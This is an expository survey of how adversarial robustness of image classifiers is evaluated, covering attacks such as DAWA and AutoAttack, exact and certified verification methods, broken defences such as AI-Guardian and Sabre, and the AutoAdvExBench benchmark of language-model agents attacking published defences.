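In AutoAttack, an attack succeeds when the network's label changes. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence, DUCAT, for which this is the wrong goal, in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. DUCAT gives every class a second, "dummy" class, so a network for ten classes has 20 logits. During training, the network learns to put ordinary images of cats in the class "cat" and adversarial ones in the class "dummy cat". When the network is in use, the defence maps "dummy cat" back to "cat".

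Suppose the logits for a photograph of a cat are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". An attack that lowers "cat" to 3.9 has changed the label to "dummy cat", so it counts as a success and the search may stop. But the defence still returns "cat". To fool it, some other class must beat both cat classes. With K ordinary classes and the dummy for class y in position y + K, this means

$$\max(Z_y,\,Z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}Z_i<0.$$

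The defence looks too strong if the evaluator searches with the usual criterion and then counts the defence's final labels. Counting every dummy label as an error would make it look too weak.

DAWA attacks both classes at once. It raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the correct class and one for its dummy, after dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest so that their scale doesn't matter. The weight on the correct class is

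$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(Z_y-Z_{y+K})}},$$

and the dummy gets 1 − α. With c = 2, a correct class that leads its dummy by 1 gets a weight of 0.88. Most of the effort therefore goes into whichever of the two is currently ahead, but the other never drops out completely.

Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training at 8/255:

| Dataset | Training combined with DUCAT | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
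|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the first network, DAWA reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in its whole run. More computation would not have helped AutoAttack, because it was optimising the wrong objective.

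Dummy classes may have made adversarial training less effective. The first network is a ResNet-18, and an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's study kept 43.21% accuracy at the same limit. The comparison is only rough because the two groups trained their networks differently. The DUCAT network also classifies more unaltered images correctly, 88.81% against 83.34%, and it may have lost some robustness in exchange.

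Another possible test is to merge each class with its dummy by keeping the larger of the two logits, then run AutoAttack on the result. Yu and colleagues write that attacking the combined output isn't enough, but give no separate figures for that attack.

### One attack in several versions

The reliability of a fixed test depends on the program that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of AttackBench, a project that tests attacks instead of defences. It ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass through the network, limits every attack to the same total, and keeps the best perturbation an attack finds, even if the attack itself would have returned a later one.

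It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that all the attacks together achieved. Draw the network's robust accuracy against ε, and let A be the area under the curve for one attack and A* the area for the best combined result. If the accuracy without an attack is ρ₀ and the best curve reaches zero at ε₀, the score is

$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}.$$

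With ρ₀ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 10, the total area is 9. If the best combined result leaves an area of 3 and a particular attack leaves 4.5, that attack scores (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%.

The version of APGD in the AdvLib library scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in ART, another popular library, scored only 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other attacks in public libraries crashed or mixed up class labels. Two papers could therefore both report a test with APGD even though one used a much weaker attack.

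This is a problem for people who assemble their own AutoAttack from a library. RobustBench reduces the problem by running one version of the code on every network. Croce and Hein published their code, and APGD from its original source also scored well on AttackBench, so the advice is to use the original code and name the version.

### What a single ε leaves out

RobustBench ranks networks at one ε for each dataset and distance. Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255, while network B has 65% and 40%. A would rank higher on a leaderboard that uses 8/255, but B would be the better choice against an attacker who can make changes of up to 12/255.

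Scionis and colleagues examined how often this happens in 20 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. When they varied ε, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking. Many of these changes may involve small differences in accuracy. Under L∞, they found only one pair of networks, both for ImageNet, whose curves cross at an ε above the standard one.

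They propose to rank networks by the area under the whole curve instead. This avoids choosing one ε, but it gives equal weight to every ε up to the point where the most robust network in the comparison fails on the last image. Some of that range may not matter to someone who cares only about invisible changes. Publishing the curve itself lets readers choose which values of ε to consider.

Their results also show how well AutoAttack still does what it was built for. They scored it as AttackBench scores attacks, against the best combined result from their own collection. Under L∞, AutoAttack scored at least 98.2% on all 30 networks. Their own combination of attacks did at least as well on ten of the 13 networks kept aside for testing, and AutoAttack did better on the other three. AutoAttack was weaker under other distances, with lowest scores of about 93.7% for L2 and 93.6% for L1. The comparison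 shows only that other known attacks do little better under L∞, because the score doesn't account for adversarial examples that every attack misses.

### The case for keeping a standard test

Publishing a fixed test gives designers a target. A defence can pass because it has a feature that the test handles badly, whether or not its designers intended this. MeanSparse and DUCAT, for example, both did better under AutoAttack than they should have.

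Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for any new defence, not a definitive one. A low robust accuracy on this test is conclusive, whoever runs it. Running it would have required no knowledge of the defences and would have corrected 48 of the 49 original evaluations of deterministic networks. Experts could then have spent their time on the few that remained.

A common test also lets researchers compare defences that no one has attacked by hand. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, Croce and colleagues found that the best submitted attack was only 0.03 points stronger than the next best. This small gap suggests that AutoAttack's figures for plain adversarial training are nearly as low as current attacks can make them, though the gap may be larger on other networks because attack designers have practised on this one for years.

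High robust accuracy under AutoAttack deserves less trust the more a defence differs from plain adversarial training. For defences that add something to a trained network, MeanSparse suggests the easy check of running AutoAttack with and without the addition. If the addition appears to raise robust accuracy, the evaluator should attack it specifically, for example with BPDA, before believing the improvement. For a defence that changes what the labels mean, as DUCAT does, the evaluator first has to define what counts as fooling it, then check that the attack is designed to achieve that.

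## Checking attacks against mathematical proofs

Comparing attacks can't reveal adversarial examples that all of them miss. But for some networks, a program can compute the true robust accuracy or prove a lower bound on it, which shows how much an attack may have missed.

The exact methods depend on a property of the ReLU, the most common kind of neuron. It computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x), so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs x. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the network is linear, and finding the smallest perturbation is a routine calculation. The difficulty is the number of choices, since fifty neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

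### The nearest adversarial example on a small network

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids trying most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows inconsistent values for a neuron's input and output and corrects them as it goes. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when it has to.

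Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to measure how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to the smallest possible distortion. For a given image, target label and distance d, Reluplex either returns an adversarial example within d or proves that none exists. They started with the distance found by the attack and used binary search to narrow the range containing the minimum to less than 0.001. If the starting distance is 0.042, this takes at most six calls to the solver.

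Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. They also trained a second version with Mądry's adversarial training. Ten test images with nine wrong labels each gave 90 tasks per network and distance, but Reluplex ran out of time on many of them. The table covers the tasks it solved:

| Network | Distance | Tasks solved | Carlini–Wagner, mean | True minimum, mean | Average improvement |
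|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Under L∞, the attack's distortion was therefore about 12% from the minimum on average. Six tasks are too few to say much about L1 on the ordinary network. The solved tasks may also not be typical. On the 52 L∞ tasks that Reluplex could not finish for the ordinary network, the attack's mean distortion was about 0.078, almost twice its mean on the solved tasks, and nobody knows how close that was to the minimum.

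In many individual tasks, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the one the attack found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. It found the nearest example when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards that example, but random first steps didn't help much. Random restarts, the usual remedy, may therefore miss such examples too.

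Reluplex solved 35 of the L∞ tasks for both networks. On these, adversarial training raised the mean smallest distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can find closer adversarial examples on these tasks, because the solver has proved that none exist. The attack's distortions were above the minimum by similar amounts on both networks, 12% and 11%, so adversarial training had not just made the attack worse. But in seven of the 35 tasks, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. Although the proof covers only these tasks on one very small network, it is much better evidence than a failed attack.

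### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact verification two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. They used a mixed-integer solver, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can require some variables to be 0 or 1. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then y = max(0, x) is equivalent to

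$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x.

Take a network with one pixel and one ReLU, in which the correct label leads by

$$0.5-\max(0,\ 20\delta-1).$$

With ε = 0.1, the neuron's input lies between −3 and 1. If a = 0, the lead is 0.5. If a = 1, y can reach 1 and the lead can fall to −0.5, so the solver returns δ = 0.1 as an adversarial example. With ε = 0.07, y can't exceed 0.4, so the lead is at least 0.1 and the solver proves that the network is robust on this image. The true smallest distortion is 0.075.

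A neuron needs the variable a only if it can switch between on and off within the allowed region. Tjeng and colleagues first bound each neuron's input with a fast, rough method, then use a slower one only where the rough bounds don't settle whether the neuron can switch. In one MNIST network, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs could switch at ε = 0.1. Because so few units need the variable, the solver could handle a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, of which about 1,900 could switch.

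### How much PGD missed

The table compares exact robust accuracy under L∞ with the upper bound from PGD and the best lower bound from earlier proof methods. All but one of the networks had undergone certified training, which lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two CIFAR-10 entries are ranges because the solver reached its 20-minute time limit on a few images.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Earlier proof | Exact | PGD |
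|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | certified | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | certified | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | certified | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 46.41% | 49.80–50.16% | 51.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 21.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 23.48% |

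PGD overestimated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point at ε = 0.1, but by almost ten points at ε = 0.4. For the MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the earlier proof underestimated it by 13.5 points. Without the exact value, nobody could have known how much of the 23-point gap between the two estimates came from a weak attack and how much from a loose proof.

In the one-pixel network, PGD can miss an adversarial example even though nobody has tampered with the gradient. The neuron is off below δ = 0.05, so the gradient there is zero and PGD doesn't move. It succeeds only if its random start lands above 0.05. The chance of that is about 19% at ε = 0.08, 25% at ε = 0.1 and 37.5% at ε = 0.2. In real networks too, PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was much closer than ε, and failed far more often when it was only just within the limit.

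Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its nearest adversarial examples lie just inside ε, which would make it look robust under PGD. In the one-pixel example, ten random starts at ε = 0.1 would reduce the risk of a miss from 75% to about 6%, and AutoAttack's variety of attacks would presumably also help. One therefore cannot subtract the measured gaps from other results as a fixed correction, especially results for much larger networks.

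### Loose proofs

To save time, many verifiers check a larger set of outputs than the network can produce. If even the worst output in that set has the correct label, the network is robust. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. These verifiers are called incomplete, and the simplest of them uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron, layer by layer.

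In another one-pixel network, the correct label might lead by

$$1.5-\max(0,\ 10\delta)-\max(0,\ -10\delta).$$

The two neurons are never on at the same time, so the lead is 1.5 − 10|δ| and the smallest adversarial distortion is 0.15. IBP bounds each neuron separately, at up to 10ε. Its lower bound on the lead is therefore 1.5 − 20ε, which proves robustness only for ε below 0.075. On small MNIST networks without certified training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound from incomplete verifiers on the smallest adversarial distortion under L∞ was less than half the true value.

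A network can also gain certified accuracy, the share of test images with both a correct label and a certificate, without becoming more robust. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in one layer of a network and the smallest 25% in the other to zero. Certified accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%, but the share of images for which the solver found adversarial examples also rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.0%. The smaller network was easier to verify, so the solver ran out of time less often.

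### Randomized smoothing

Exact solvers can't handle the large networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by proving something about a different classifier. Given any network f, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when random noise disturbs the image:

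$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If f gives the most common label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then g returns that label for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

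The proof asks how much of its share the label could lose when an attacker moves the image by δ. Of all classifiers that give the label a share p at x, the one that loses most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Only the direction of δ then matters, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the label's share is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

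This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and the share cannot fall to 50% until the perturbation reaches 0.64. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the argument doesn't depend on how f works internally. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if only p is known.

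Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so their program uses a lower confidence bound instead. It picks the most common label among 100 noisy copies of the image, then classifies another 100,000 to calculate the bound. If 90,000 of these get the label, the bound is about 0.897, and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 that p = 0.9 would give. The certificate is therefore statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance for each image that the certified radius is too large. Among 10,000 images, one should expect no more than about ten false certificates. The number of copies also limits the radius, to about 3.8σ when all 100,000 get the same label and 1.5σ if only 100 copies were used.

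On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, taking 110 seconds for each. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

The certificate covers only g. A tiny perturbation may still change the label f gives to a single image, so anyone who deploys f without the noise has no guarantee. Each prediction from g requires classifying many noisy copies of the image, and g sometimes abstains. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of unaltered images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by using a perturbation inside the certified radius to reduce the label's share to just above one half.

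### Certified and attack-based accuracy

For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 4/255, Tramèr's comparison gives 39% certified accuracy for one network and 79% accuracy under attack for another. Because these figures come from different networks, they aren't lower and upper bounds on one network's true robust accuracy, as the figures for each MNIST network were.

Part of the gap comes from making networks easy to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, while networks with certified training classify fewer unaltered images correctly and are less robust to attacks. He still calls the gap between certified and attack-based robustness "ever-present". No useful proof therefore supports the 73.71% that RobustBench lists for its CIFAR-10 record holder at 8/255.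 The true value could be slightly lower or much lower, though years of attacks on similar networks make a large error less likely.

The best recent training methods for L∞ certificates combine an attack with IBP. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

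The first term trains the network to give adversarial examples the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives to the unaltered images. The second makes the network easier to certify. Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy to date for ReLU networks on several benchmarks, up to 5.4 percentage points higher than a related form of distillation. The gain is real but small relative to a gap like the one in Tramèr's comparison.

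*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any method in a 2023 comparison, at L2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The comparison doesn't cover methods published since then, so these results may not be the highest as of 2026. On ImageNet, methods that use diffusion models did better.

### Rounding errors

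Most proofs treat pixels and weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to contradict the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove that the network was robust on it. Then they used the verifier to find the allowed perturbation closest to changing the label, and added random changes of about 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors changed the network's label.

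They tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five programs that carry out the same network calculations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. One fast but less precise program accounted for 32 of the 82. The same weights can therefore be robust on one computer and not on another.

Jia and Rinard had chosen the brightness of their images to sit at the verifier's limit, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used unaltered test images. They searched just inside the certified L2 radius and found adversarial examples up to 15% of the time on an MNIST neural network. The rate was lower, but not zero, when they also allowed for rounding in the size of the perturbation. These perturbations can be smaller than the certified radius by as little as the 13th decimal place, so they hardly affect robust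 accuracy at a round number like ε = 0.1, though they matter more to someone who relies on a certificate against a determined attacker.

Claiming a slightly smaller radius is unsound, because the rounding error depends on the network and the data, and a malicious designer can build a network that makes it larger. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) continues work on the problem.

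### A certificate for the wrong distance

A much larger error comes from comparing certificates for different distances. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 79.78% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 8/255. This is not comparable with the RobustBench record of 73.71%, which is for an L∞ radius of 8/255. The L2 limit lets an attacker change one colour value by 8 levels, or 64 values by one level each. The L∞ limit allows an L2 distortion of up to 1.74, about 55 times as large.

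The same network's certified accuracy was 80.33% at an L2 radius of 2/255, so quadrupling the radius lowered it by only about half a percentage point. Radii this small barely test the network. The certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the L∞ limit, but this network's average certified radius was 1.18.

The difference grows with the size of the image. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, RobustBench's L∞ limit of 4/255 allows an L2 distortion of about 6, whereas Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy had fallen to 12% at an L2 radius of 3.0. Other kinds of noise can give certificates for other distances. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), for example, reports results for L1. An L1 radius of 3 covers replacing any three colour values in a CIFAR-10 image completely, but only a quarter of a level per value when the change is spread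 evenly over the whole image.

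## Defences broken since 2023, by people and by language models

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published defensive distillation in 2016. It accepted two more defences of image classifiers, in 2023 and 2024, even though the evaluation guidelines had been available since 2019 and AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, since 2020. Nicholas Carlini's attacks reduced the robust accuracy of both defences to zero.

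### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, by Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen, keeps part of the classifier secret. The defender can publish a network f, but the protected version runs on a server that alters every image first. The alteration, called a trigger, overwrites some of the pixels with a fixed pattern Z:

$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z.$$

The mask M is 1 for pixels that the server keeps and 0 for those it overwrites. Training teaches f to give an ordinary image its correct label y, but to give the same image with the trigger a different label, P(y), where P is a secret reshuffling of the labels. The server then reverses the reshuffling:

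$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

Suppose P turns 3 into 7. When someone submits a handwritten 3, the server adds the trigger, f returns 7, and the server translates this back to 3. An attacker without the trigger may find a perturbation that makes f mistake the 3 for a 5, but it will probably fail on the server, where the trigger is added. The designers argued that an attacker would have to "hack the server" to obtain the trigger, and claimed 98% robustness.

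Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secrets without breaking into anything. He kept the designers' threat model, in which the attacker knows f and its gradients, and can also send images to the server and read the logits it returns. His attack has three steps:

1. To find the mask, send an all-black image and then images with a single white pixel. If a white pixel doesn't change the logits, the server must be overwriting it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
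2. To find P, run ten steps of PGD on f for every pair of labels and note which wrong label is easiest to reach from each correct one. Because f has learned to answer P(y) when the trigger changes part of the image, the easiest wrong label is P(y). This step needs no queries.
3. To find the pattern, start with a guess and adjust it by gradient descent until f, with the guessed trigger, gives the same outputs as the server. Each query returns ten logits, so about 78 are enough for an MNIST image, and the attacker can reuse those from the first step.

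Each step worked perfectly on 100 networks that Carlini had trained with different secrets. Once the attacker knows the secrets, the server is an ordinary network, and ordinary attacks work. On the designers' own networks, targeted attacks at ε = 0.25 succeeded 92% of the time and accuracy fell to 0%. (Carlini also gives the remaining robustness as 8%, which is probably the share of targeted attacks that failed.)

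The 2019 guidelines allow a defence to have a secret only if attackers can't work it out from the network's outputs, and AI-Guardian's designers had not tried to extract theirs. If the server had returned only labels, the first and third steps would have been harder, but the defence might still have been broken. Carlini mentions another attack that sent no queries to the server and worked well, though less well than this one.

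The original results already showed that something was wrong. The designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. They also reported a success rate below 30% at an L∞ limit of 2.0. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that limit lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The designers have acknowledged that Carlini's attack fools their defence.

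GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the code for the attack, but Carlini supplied the ideas and fixed simple bugs by hand when that was quicker. Some of his ideas were bad, such as trying to recover the pattern before he knew P, and GPT-4 implemented those too, with no objection in its replies. He was certain he would have been faster on his own.

### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters noise out of an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They claimed that the best attacks on Sabre succeeded 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence.

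In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found results in the Sabre paper that no correct evaluation could produce. One was an accuracy of about 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a limit that lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. Another was that accuracy on a dataset of spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems after Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and a picture of the relevant part of the paper.

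The cause was one line of code, in which Sabre's designers wrapped its filter in BPDA, which replaces the filter's gradient with that of the identity function. BPDA helps when a preprocessor has no useful gradient, but Sabre's filter has a usable one, which BPDA discarded.

A simpler filter shows how much this can weaken an attack. Suppose the filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the slopes of the loss with respect to the filtered pixels are 1 and −0.8. BPDA uses these slopes for the original pixels, so the attack raises the first by ε and lowers the second by ε, which leaves the average and the loss unchanged. The true slope is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1 for both original pixels. An attack that uses it raises both by ε and increases the loss by 0.2ε.

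When Carlini removed the wrapping, the designers' own seven-step attack reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 5% at ε = 0.3, and 100 steps reduced it to 0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it also fell to 0%. The designers acknowledged this and changed the code, and they did so twice more as he broke each new version:

| Version of the code | Designers' main change | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
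| Original | – | removed BPDA from the filter | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | rounded the pixels first | put BPDA around the rounding | attack succeeds 21% of the time on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third (late May 2024) | rounded to eight levels inside the filter | left out the rounding while attacking | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth (4 June 2024) | removed all rounding | reversed the direction of every step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

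The second version contains the strangest error. Ordinary rounding has a slope of zero, so the designers wrote a substitute that was meant to be differentiable. If u is the pixel value after scaling, their code computes

$$r(u)=\lfloor u\rfloor+s-e\,u,$$

where ⌊u⌋ is u rounded down, s is 0 or 1 depending on which whole number is nearer, and e is a constant. Between jumps the slope is −e, so the function falls slightly as the pixel gets brighter. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny negative slope sends it the wrong way. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen.

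On MNIST, the rounded version of Sabre resists most attacks, but this is because of the rounding. Most pixels of a handwritten digit are almost black or almost white, so a change of at most 0.3 rarely moves one past the midpoint, and rounding to 0 or 1 undoes the change. An earlier paper had reported that attacks succeeded 13% of the time against such rounding alone, so adding Sabre seems to have reduced robustness. When Carlini rounded to the nearest tenth instead, the attack succeeded every time.

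The third version rounds without any substitute, so its gradient is exactly zero. PGD never moves from its starting point, and the defence appears to have 90% robust accuracy. The designers' reference attack raises the fourth version's accuracy to 100%. Carlini reasoned that moving in the opposite direction should lower the accuracy, and it did. He couldn't say why the gradient points backwards.

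The revisions also made it unclear what the designers had originally tested. They first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre and that they had left it out of the released code by accident. They later said that the fourth version, the last in Carlini's account, matched the original experiments. But that version has no rounding, and it gives 100% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, where their paper reports 93%. Carlini sent them adversarial examples for it, but they did not agree to check them.

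Sabre's designers answered the criticisms of their evaluation in a statement that Carlini printed in full. They objected to using GPT-4 to judge research, because language models make factual errors. The objection is fair in general, but Carlini had checked both findings, and anyone can check them against the published numbers. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre filtering noisier inputs more strongly. On the grey images, they accepted the argument in theory but replied that no attack is guaranteed to find such perturbations. If so, their 92.66% measures how often one attack failed, and the network's true robust accuracy could be far lower.

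The Sabre paper also used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most successful of several fixed attacks for each image, and it left attacks designed against Sabre to future work. A reader who knew the usual meaning would have read its claim of robustness to adaptive attacks as much stronger than its tests supported.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that takes an image at several resolutions, with some random noise added, and combines predictions from several of its layers. When they attacked it, the perturbations often looked like the target class to a person. This seemed good evidence that the gradients were informative.

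Jie Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later that year. They found that its randomness and how it combined predictions masked the gradients, and that attacks adapted to both features eliminated most of its reported robust accuracy. Recognisable perturbations are therefore not enough to rule out gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues had relied on similar evidence in 2020, but only as one of several reasons to stop attacking a defence.

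### Can a language model attack a defence unaided?

Each of these defences was broken because someone with experience chose to spend time on it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work without an expert. They gave the models tools to run programs and edit files, a set-up known as an agent, and asked them to attack published defences.

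To find the defences, they started with 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, picked out 1,652 that might propose defences. The researchers then hand-picked 211 that had public code and differed from one another. They left out most variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. The code for most of the 211 still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations.

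They added 24 defences from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had written in 2020. These defences also come from the literature, but the course rewrites their code to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing the two groups shows how much an agent's success depends on tidy code.

The agent gets the defence's code, a working way to classify images with it, 1,000 images and a distortion limit, which is an L∞ distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent must return altered versions of the images, and a program checks how many of them the defence still labels correctly. An attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half its value on the unaltered images.

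This rule is easy to apply, but it can't distinguish a failed attack from a robust defence. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classifies about 87% of unaltered images correctly and keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, just over half of that, so an agent that matched AutoAttack would score a failure. Nobody knows how many of the 51 defences would survive a perfect attack, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. Carlini and colleagues consider it more informative to show each defence's remaining accuracy. They also warn that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, since some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

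General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers therefore built an agent that works through four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It failed on 20 defences at the first step, more than at any later step.

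Much of this was a software problem. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. If all 16 are among the real defences, leaving them out would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 21% to 31%.

Other failures involved the same gradient problems that had misled the defences' designers. For one defence, the agent wrote its own replacement gradient, which returned the sum of the pixels. The program ran without errors, but the gradient was useless. When a gradient existed but pointed in an unhelpful direction, the agent never worked out how to fix it. Giving the agent a paper describing a successful attack on the defence didn't help much.

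The July 2025 conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports higher scores. The table combines its results with those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the earlier version:

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

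Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Someone who had tested the models only on the exercises would have missed this difference. (The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code is uncertain. The earlier version of the paper gives it as 13% in one place, six of 51 in another and nine of 51 in a third.)

These appear to be the latest published results, and they were 15 months old in October 2026. The public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably break more than 37%. But they may also have seen the benchmark's defences and the attacks on them during training, so a fair new test would need more recently published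 defences.

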